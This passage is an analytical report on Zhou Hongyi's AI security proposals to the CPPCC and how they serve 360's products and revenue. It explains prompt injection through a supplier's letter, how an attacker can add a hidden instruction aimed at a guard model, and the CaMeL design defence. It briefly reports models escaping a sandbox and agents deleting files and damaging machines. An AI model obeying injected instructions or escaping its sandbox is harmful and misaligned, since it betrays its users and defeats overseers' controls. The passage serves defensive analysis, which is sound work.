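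Zhou has therefore shifted some of his attention from defending against attackers to how AI models themselves behave. He had already warned in May 2025 that a hallucinating agent might stop a production line, and he still devotes much of his speeches to hackers. The shift sped up after the March 2026 session, too late to affect his CPPCC requests so far. His proposed solution has changed less than his view of the problem. He would give a company's agents "guards" that can observe them, stop them and shut down their sandboxes, but he still holds that only other AI systems can fight an AI system that is out of control.

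### Can one model guard another?

The argument for the slogan is based on speed, scale and a shortage of experts. In *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), the text of his June speech, Zhou imagines a developer releasing a patch in the morning. By noon, an AI system has identified the flaw from the patch, and by evening an attacker is exploiting it on unpatched machines, too soon for a security team that needs weeks to respond.

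Zhou argues that an AI hacker with only 60 or 70 per cent of an expert's skill is still formidable, because an attacker can copy it in huge numbers. Human experts can study only one target at a time, and few people are good at finding serious flaws. He cites a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that went undetected for 27 years until Mythos found it in less than a day. He estimates that finding a valuable flaw with Mythos costs perhaps under $1,000 in computing on average.

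Some of his other figures, such as a hundredfold gain in speed and a thousandfold fall in cost, are suspiciously round. The general argument is still persuasive for security agents that search code, because their mistakes do fairly little harm. If an agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist, an engineer loses some time trying to reproduce it. The case for filtering models is also good, since no company can pay people to read every message that passes through thousands of agents. But a filter's mistakes do more harm, because wrongly passing the supplier's letter lets the attack in.

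A guarding model can also share the weaknesses of the model it guards. If both are language models, the same wording may work against both, and an attacker can add a second hidden instruction aimed at the guard. Suppose the factory's assistant follows 10 per cent of injections and its filter misses 10 per cent. If these failures are independent, 1 per cent of attacks succeed. If the filter misses exactly the attacks that the assistant follows, 10 per cent still succeed, as they would without the filter.

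Even a 1 per cent attack success rate is a poor result against the attackers Zhou describes. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and hacker agents make repeated attempts easy. His argument about scale therefore supports automated defence, but it also raises the standard that a filter has to meet. In research from 2025 and 2026, model-based defences generally stop many known attacks but become much less reliable when attackers adapt to them.

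Zhou argued in October that every agent with a strong goal tends to stop at nothing to achieve it. If so, the same is true of a security agent, which has a goal and often more access than the agents it watches. An attacker who took over a security agent with the power to stop production could halt it without using the assistant. Companies can reduce the danger by building the security agent on a different base model, showing it only the action that an agent proposes, and allowing it only to refuse that action, though its judgement could still be wrong.

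### Limiting an agent's permissions by design

The alternative is to arrange the system so that an injection can do little harm even when it fools the model. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, propose a system of this kind called CaMeL. It splits the work between two models and leaves enforcement to ordinary software. In the pump factory, it would work roughly like this:

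1. A planning model sees the buyer's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, obtains a summary and emails that to her manager.
2. A separate model reads the letter and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot search files, send email or touch the production line.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the company's rules, such as who may receive confidential information.

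The hidden paragraph may fool the model that reads the letter, but it cannot add a step to the program, and none of the program's existing steps opens the price list or changes a setting on the line. This protection does not depend on a model detecting the attack.

The method makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for testing agents, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks with provable security, while an undefended system solved 84 per cent. Someone must also write and maintain the rules, and employees who face too many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, perhaps by inserting a false bank account for the next payment. The method is also awkward for open-ended jobs in which the agent must read a document before it knows what to do next.

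Zhou's call for controls that can block an agent points in this direction, but it is unclear from accounts of his September speeches whether fixed rules or another model would decide what to block. The choice matters because a fixed rule against changing production settings holds however persuasive the letter is. His reported requests to the CPPCC favour security products and the firms that make them. They do not include a requirement that companies give an agent only the access its task needs. For many companies, limiting access would be cheaper than a second layer of AI.

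Fixed limits still depend on the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's models left their sandbox by exploiting a flaw in it. The security agents that Zhou wants the state to support are well suited to searching that software for flaws before another agent finds them.

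## How the proposals relate to 360's products and business

In 2024 and 2026, Zhou asked the state to support companies with both security and AI skills, and 360 presents itself to investors as one. It calls "AI plus security" its twin strategy in its annual report for 2024 (三六零, *2024 年年度报告*) and in the summary of its 2025 report printed by the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2026).

### What 360 was selling at the time

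| Zhou's request | 360's product or plan | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: support for firms with both security and AI skills | Security Large Model 3.0 | March 2024 | Detects threats to computer networks, including ransomware and long-running hacking campaigns |
| 2025: support for chain-leading firms that protect models, knowledge bases and agents | No matching launch found; 360 lists a "Large Model Guard" among its main products for 2025 | No launch date given | Protects large models, to judge by its name |
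| 2025: a large-model security alliance | Rock Shield plan | June 2026 | Joins 360 with chip, software and cloud firms to find flaws and improve defences |
| 2026: deployment of security agents | Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen | June 2026 | Find software vulnerabilities and automate network defence |

360's Security Large Model 3.0 appeared around the time of Zhou's 2024 proposal but is only loosely related to it. The proposal was about making AI models secure, whereas the product is a model that defends networks. 360 gave it free to customers who bought its standard products, which helped to sell those products. The company says it tested or delivered the model during 2024 at more than 50 large customers, in fields such as government, energy and finance, and at over 500 smaller firms.

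Zhou's other 2024 requests fit 360's business better. He asked for public infrastructure for digital security, and 360 says it has worked with local governments to build public security platforms in more than 20 large and medium-sized cities. He also asked for smaller models built for particular industries. In the first half of 2024, 360 set up a division to sell AI systems to companies and governments, and it says it has trained and delivered models in nearly 20 fields.

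360 used Zhou's 2025 arguments to describe its market to investors. The market description in the annual report that followed the session repeats his warning about the base model, the knowledge base and the agent almost point for point, then his defence of hallucination as a source of creativity.

The 2026 request most closely matches 360's products. Zhou named agents that handle vulnerabilities and agents that trace attacks, and less than four months later 360 launched one tool for finding vulnerabilities and another for responding to attacks. The company already counted a "swarm" of security agents among its main products for 2025, so Zhou was asking the state to support a type of product that 360 already had. This doesn't prove that he wrote the requests to sell the products, since the founder of a security company will naturally advise on the problems its engineers are working on.

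### Tulongfeng, Yitianzhen and the Rock Shield plan

Zhou presented the two tools on 24 June 2026 at ISC.AI, a cybersecurity conference in Beijing. He called Tulongfeng "China's version of Mythos", according to the Reuters report *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (AsiaOne, 2026). Tulongfeng combines AI models with experts' experience, databases of known vulnerabilities and automated tools, and searches open-source code, operating systems, office software and agent platforms.

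Yitianzhen is a defensive tool. According to Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), a piece of company publicity, it plans its own tasks based on conditions on a live network, decides which alarms matter and coordinates the response. Zhou considers it necessary because nobody can find every vulnerability, even with a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify either count. The authorities may not have finished checking the rest, and 360 may not have submitted them all, so the unconfirmed findings were not necessarily false alarms. But the confirmed count is the better measure of what the tool had demonstrably achieved, because a raw total can include trivial flaws and mistakes.

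Caijing's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛* (2026), also company publicity, put the total at more than 10,000 by September. 360 said these included flaws in Windows and Office that had gone undetected for years, and valuable ones in OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex. This time it did not say how many the authorities had confirmed.

Zhou claimed that Tulongfeng had "Mythos-equivalent capabilities", but he also said that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic capability. Both statements can be true, because a system built on a weaker model could match a stronger one if it had better tools and more expert guidance. Zhou compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team. To show that Tulongfeng matches Mythos, 360 would have to run both on the same code with similar budgets, then compare the serious flaws found and the false alarms raised. Its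 published totals do not provide this comparison.

Through the Rock Shield plan (*Panshi zhi Dun*), 360 offers the tools first to important Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure. The first members include the chip designers Hygon, Phytium and Biren, the operating-system makers Kylin and UnionTech, the database company Dameng, and China Mobile's cloud business. Zhou compared the plan to Glasswing, an alliance that he said uses Mythos to protect American infrastructure. He wanted access limited to authorised organisations because unrestricted use would let ordinary people carry out cyberattacks.

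The plan resembles the alliance Zhou requested in 2025, except that 360 started it and supplies the main tools. TMTPost's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026) reported that the plan had 20 partners and would look for flaws in critical infrastructure for free. This benefits the public if the tools work, and it may also benefit 360's business. 360 built its consumer business on free antivirus software and earns advertising revenue from users of its free programs. An infrastructure operator that lets 360 search its systems for free may later pay 360 to defend them.

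### How much 360 earns from security and AI

About half of 360's revenue comes from online advertising and related services, although the company is best known for security. The figures below, in billions of yuan, come from its annual reports and leave out a small remainder.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet advertising and services | 4.166 | 4.394 |
| Internet value-added services | 1.379 | 1.950 |
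| Security and other | 1.287 | 1.446 |
| Smart hardware | 1.014 | 0.798 |
| Total revenue | 7.948 | 8.693 |
| Net profit or loss | −1.094 | 0.263 |

Security and other business brought in about 16 per cent of 360's revenue in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2025. Its revenue fell by 27 per cent in 2024, partly because customers signed off fewer projects, and was still well below the 2023 level in 2025. Zhou made his 2025 requests just after a bad year for the part of the company that stood to gain most from them.

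360 does not report AI revenue separately. Its AI features help sell advertising, office subscriptions, security products and cameras, so no single line in the accounts covers them. Lian (2026), an analyst at Bohai Securities, wrote in *AI赋能全业务布局，安全龙头迎成长新拐点* that paid AI services were growing fast and that 360 counted them under value-added services. That category grew by 41 per cent in 2025, but it also includes online games such as World of Tanks, so it does not measure AI sales alone.

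360's profit in 2025 followed three years of losses. Without one-off items it was only 35 million yuan, and total operating costs slightly exceeded revenue. In the first quarter of 2026 the company made a profit of 109 million yuan, against a loss of 273 million a year earlier. It reported cash reserves of 25 billion yuan at the end of 2024, so it was not desperate for government money, but it did need a new source of growth. Its 2025 report presents security agents to investors as one, citing a forecast by the research firm IDC that the market for them will reach 1.6 billion US dollars by 2028, more than seven times 360's current security revenue. The forecast appears to cover the whole market, so 360 would get only part of this.

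Zhou directly owns 5.35 per cent of the company, worth about 4 billion yuan at the share price in Lian's report, and controls the votes of a holding company that owns another 47.1 per cent.

### Security Claw

In March 2026, the same month that Zhou asked for state support for security agents, 360 made the elementary mistake of leaking an SSL key in its own AI agent, Security Claw. 360 had marketed the product as a safer version of OpenClaw, the "lobster" agent. According to Neowin's *China's biggest cybersecurity firm accidentally leaked an SSL key*, Zhou had promised at the launch that it would "never leak passwords".

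The installer, which anyone could download, contained a private key covering every subdomain of the product's web address, myclaw.360.cn. A website uses such a key to prove its identity and set up encrypted connections, so anyone who copies the key can pose as the site. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik drew attention to the leak on 16 March. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed by cryptographic checks that the key was genuine. TechSpot warned that criminals could use it to impersonate 360, intercept traffic or take control of the agent.

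360 replied that it had packed an internal certificate into the installer by mistake and had applied to revoke it. According to the company's statement, as reported by Coinlive, the address pointed only to the user's own computer and offered no outside service, so ordinary users were not affected. If that is right, the practical danger was much smaller than the first reports suggested, and the leak is not evidence that anybody lost a password. It is still an embarrassing error for a company that wants to protect other people's agents, and a routine check of the installer should have caught it.

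Later that month, according to DoNews, OpenClaw's founder confirmed that 360 had discovered a serious flaw in the same software that could let an attacker crash a system. 360 can evidently find real flaws in other people's agents, but it still shipped a faulty product.

By June, Zhou had given up on the approach. 360 had spent half a year trying to stop such agents from deleting files and damaging machines, and he concluded that nobody could predict what an agent would do if it was free to choose how to reach a goal. In 新京报's *周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026), he called this an unsolvable security problem inside company networks. 360 moved to agents that follow set procedures or run on isolated machines with approved tools. He also cited cost, saying a lobster agent could use over ten million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) just to check the weather.

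### A specialist's warning or a supplier's pitch?

The proposals can be read as the work of a specialist who reports what he sees. Much of Zhou's diagnosis holds up, since AI does find software flaws quickly and hijacked agents can do real damage. He also has access to evidence that few other CPPCC members could gather. 360 cites a 2025 exercise, the first in China in which outside testers attacked AI models in live use. The testers found 281 vulnerabilities, more than 60 per cent of which were specific to large models, which supports his view that conventional security products are not enough. A mere salesman would be unlikely to retreat from Security Claw as Zhou did, telling reporters that his company's recent product had an unsolvable problem.

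The proposals can also be read as a supplier asking the state to create demand. Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, leans towards this reading in its account of the June speech, *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). It noted that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", said that China needed its own system of attack and defence, and pitched his company's solution. Reuters mentioned his seat on the advisory body in its report on the launch but did not discuss a conflict of interest.

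Zhou has an open conflict of interest, since press reports routinely identify him as the founder of 360. An official who reads his advice still cannot easily separate his expert judgement from his interest as an owner of the company. Looking at who would gain from each request helps.

Several of Zhou's proposals would help 360 in particular, including special support for firms with both AI and security skills. Support for chain-leading firms would favour large companies that can organise an industry, as 360 is trying to do through Rock Shield. Deploying security agents in critical infrastructure would bring orders for products 360 already has. Connecting models to security services would also bring orders, though rivals could compete for that work.

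Other requests would have wider benefits. Security standards and evaluations would help every buyer of AI, and any qualified company could enter the open competitions he proposed in 2024. National coordination of computing power would mainly help cloud and chip companies, with 360 as one customer among many. Leniency on hallucination would protect Baidu and every other chatbot provider as well as 360's AI search service, which had over 19 million monthly users on its mobile app in March 2025.

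Even the neutral requests deserve some scrutiny. 360 says it was a core contributor to an industry alliance's document on how to evaluate security models, and it lists several certificates that its own model has earned. Companies with expertise often help write standards, and there is no sign that 360 skewed this document in its favour. But evaluations are more convincing when the people who design them don't sell the products being evaluated.

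Reading the proposals as those of a supplier explains Zhou's remedies better than it explains his diagnosis of the risks. His published requests do not include outside testing, limits on agents' access, or a duty to report incidents. An independent specialist who shared his fears would probably ask for all three, but they would burden 360 or bring it little revenue.

Zhou's June warning about his own industry complicates both readings. He said that model companies would mercilessly kill off traditional security vendors, whom he compared to chewing gum makers. Chinese shoppers used to buy gum with their small change, and sales collapsed when they began to pay by phone. He said Anthropic had built Mythos to understand and write code better, and that its ability to find flaws in bulk emerged as a side effect.

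This is a frank statement from the head of a security company, but it also promotes 360, which claims to have moved beyond traditional security. It complicates his requests too, because if strong security skills emerge from better general models, the state might get more protection by funding model developers than by funding firms like 360. His best answer is that Chinese models are still behind, so for now the expertise and tools around them matter more, though this argument weakens as the models catch up. He also pointed out that many intruders get in through weak passwords or by tricking employees, which better code will not prevent.

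### Qi Xiangdong's requests

Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the rival security company Qi-Anxin, also sits on the CPPCC's national committee. China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025) credits Qi with founding Zhou's company, Qihoo 360, where Qi became chief executive in 2005, before he started Qi-Anxin in 2014.

In March 2025, Qi described the problem much as Zhou did. He warned that AI was making attacks larger and harder to detect, and that a successful attack on a model inside a city's systems or a factory's controls could halt production and leak data. He also said Qi-Anxin had detected many attacks on DeepSeek.

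According to *AI advance prompting security safeguards* (Ouyang, 2025), Zhou wanted mandatory compliance requirements for large models and data security, regular security "health checks" for businesses, and a special fund to speed up the adoption of "AI plus security" products. The fund would also encourage leading companies in each sector to work with cybersecurity firms, an idea close to the alliance Zhou proposed the same month.

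Two competitors with access to different data describe the same threat, which makes it more likely that the threat is real. Their agreement on public money is less informative, because both companies could receive that money. That agreement suggests that Zhou's requests reflect the interests of the security industry as well as those of 360.

Zhou's and Qi's proposals differ most in how much they would make mandatory. Qi's mandatory rules and regular checks would create steady work for any security vendor, including Qi-Anxin, and in that sense his proposal is the more openly commercial of the two. It would also put firmer obligations on companies that use AI. Zhou mostly asked the government to encourage and support, and he wanted it to hold back on hallucination. The difference fits their businesses, since Qi-Anxin concentrates on security while 360 also runs AI services that stricter rules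 would bind.
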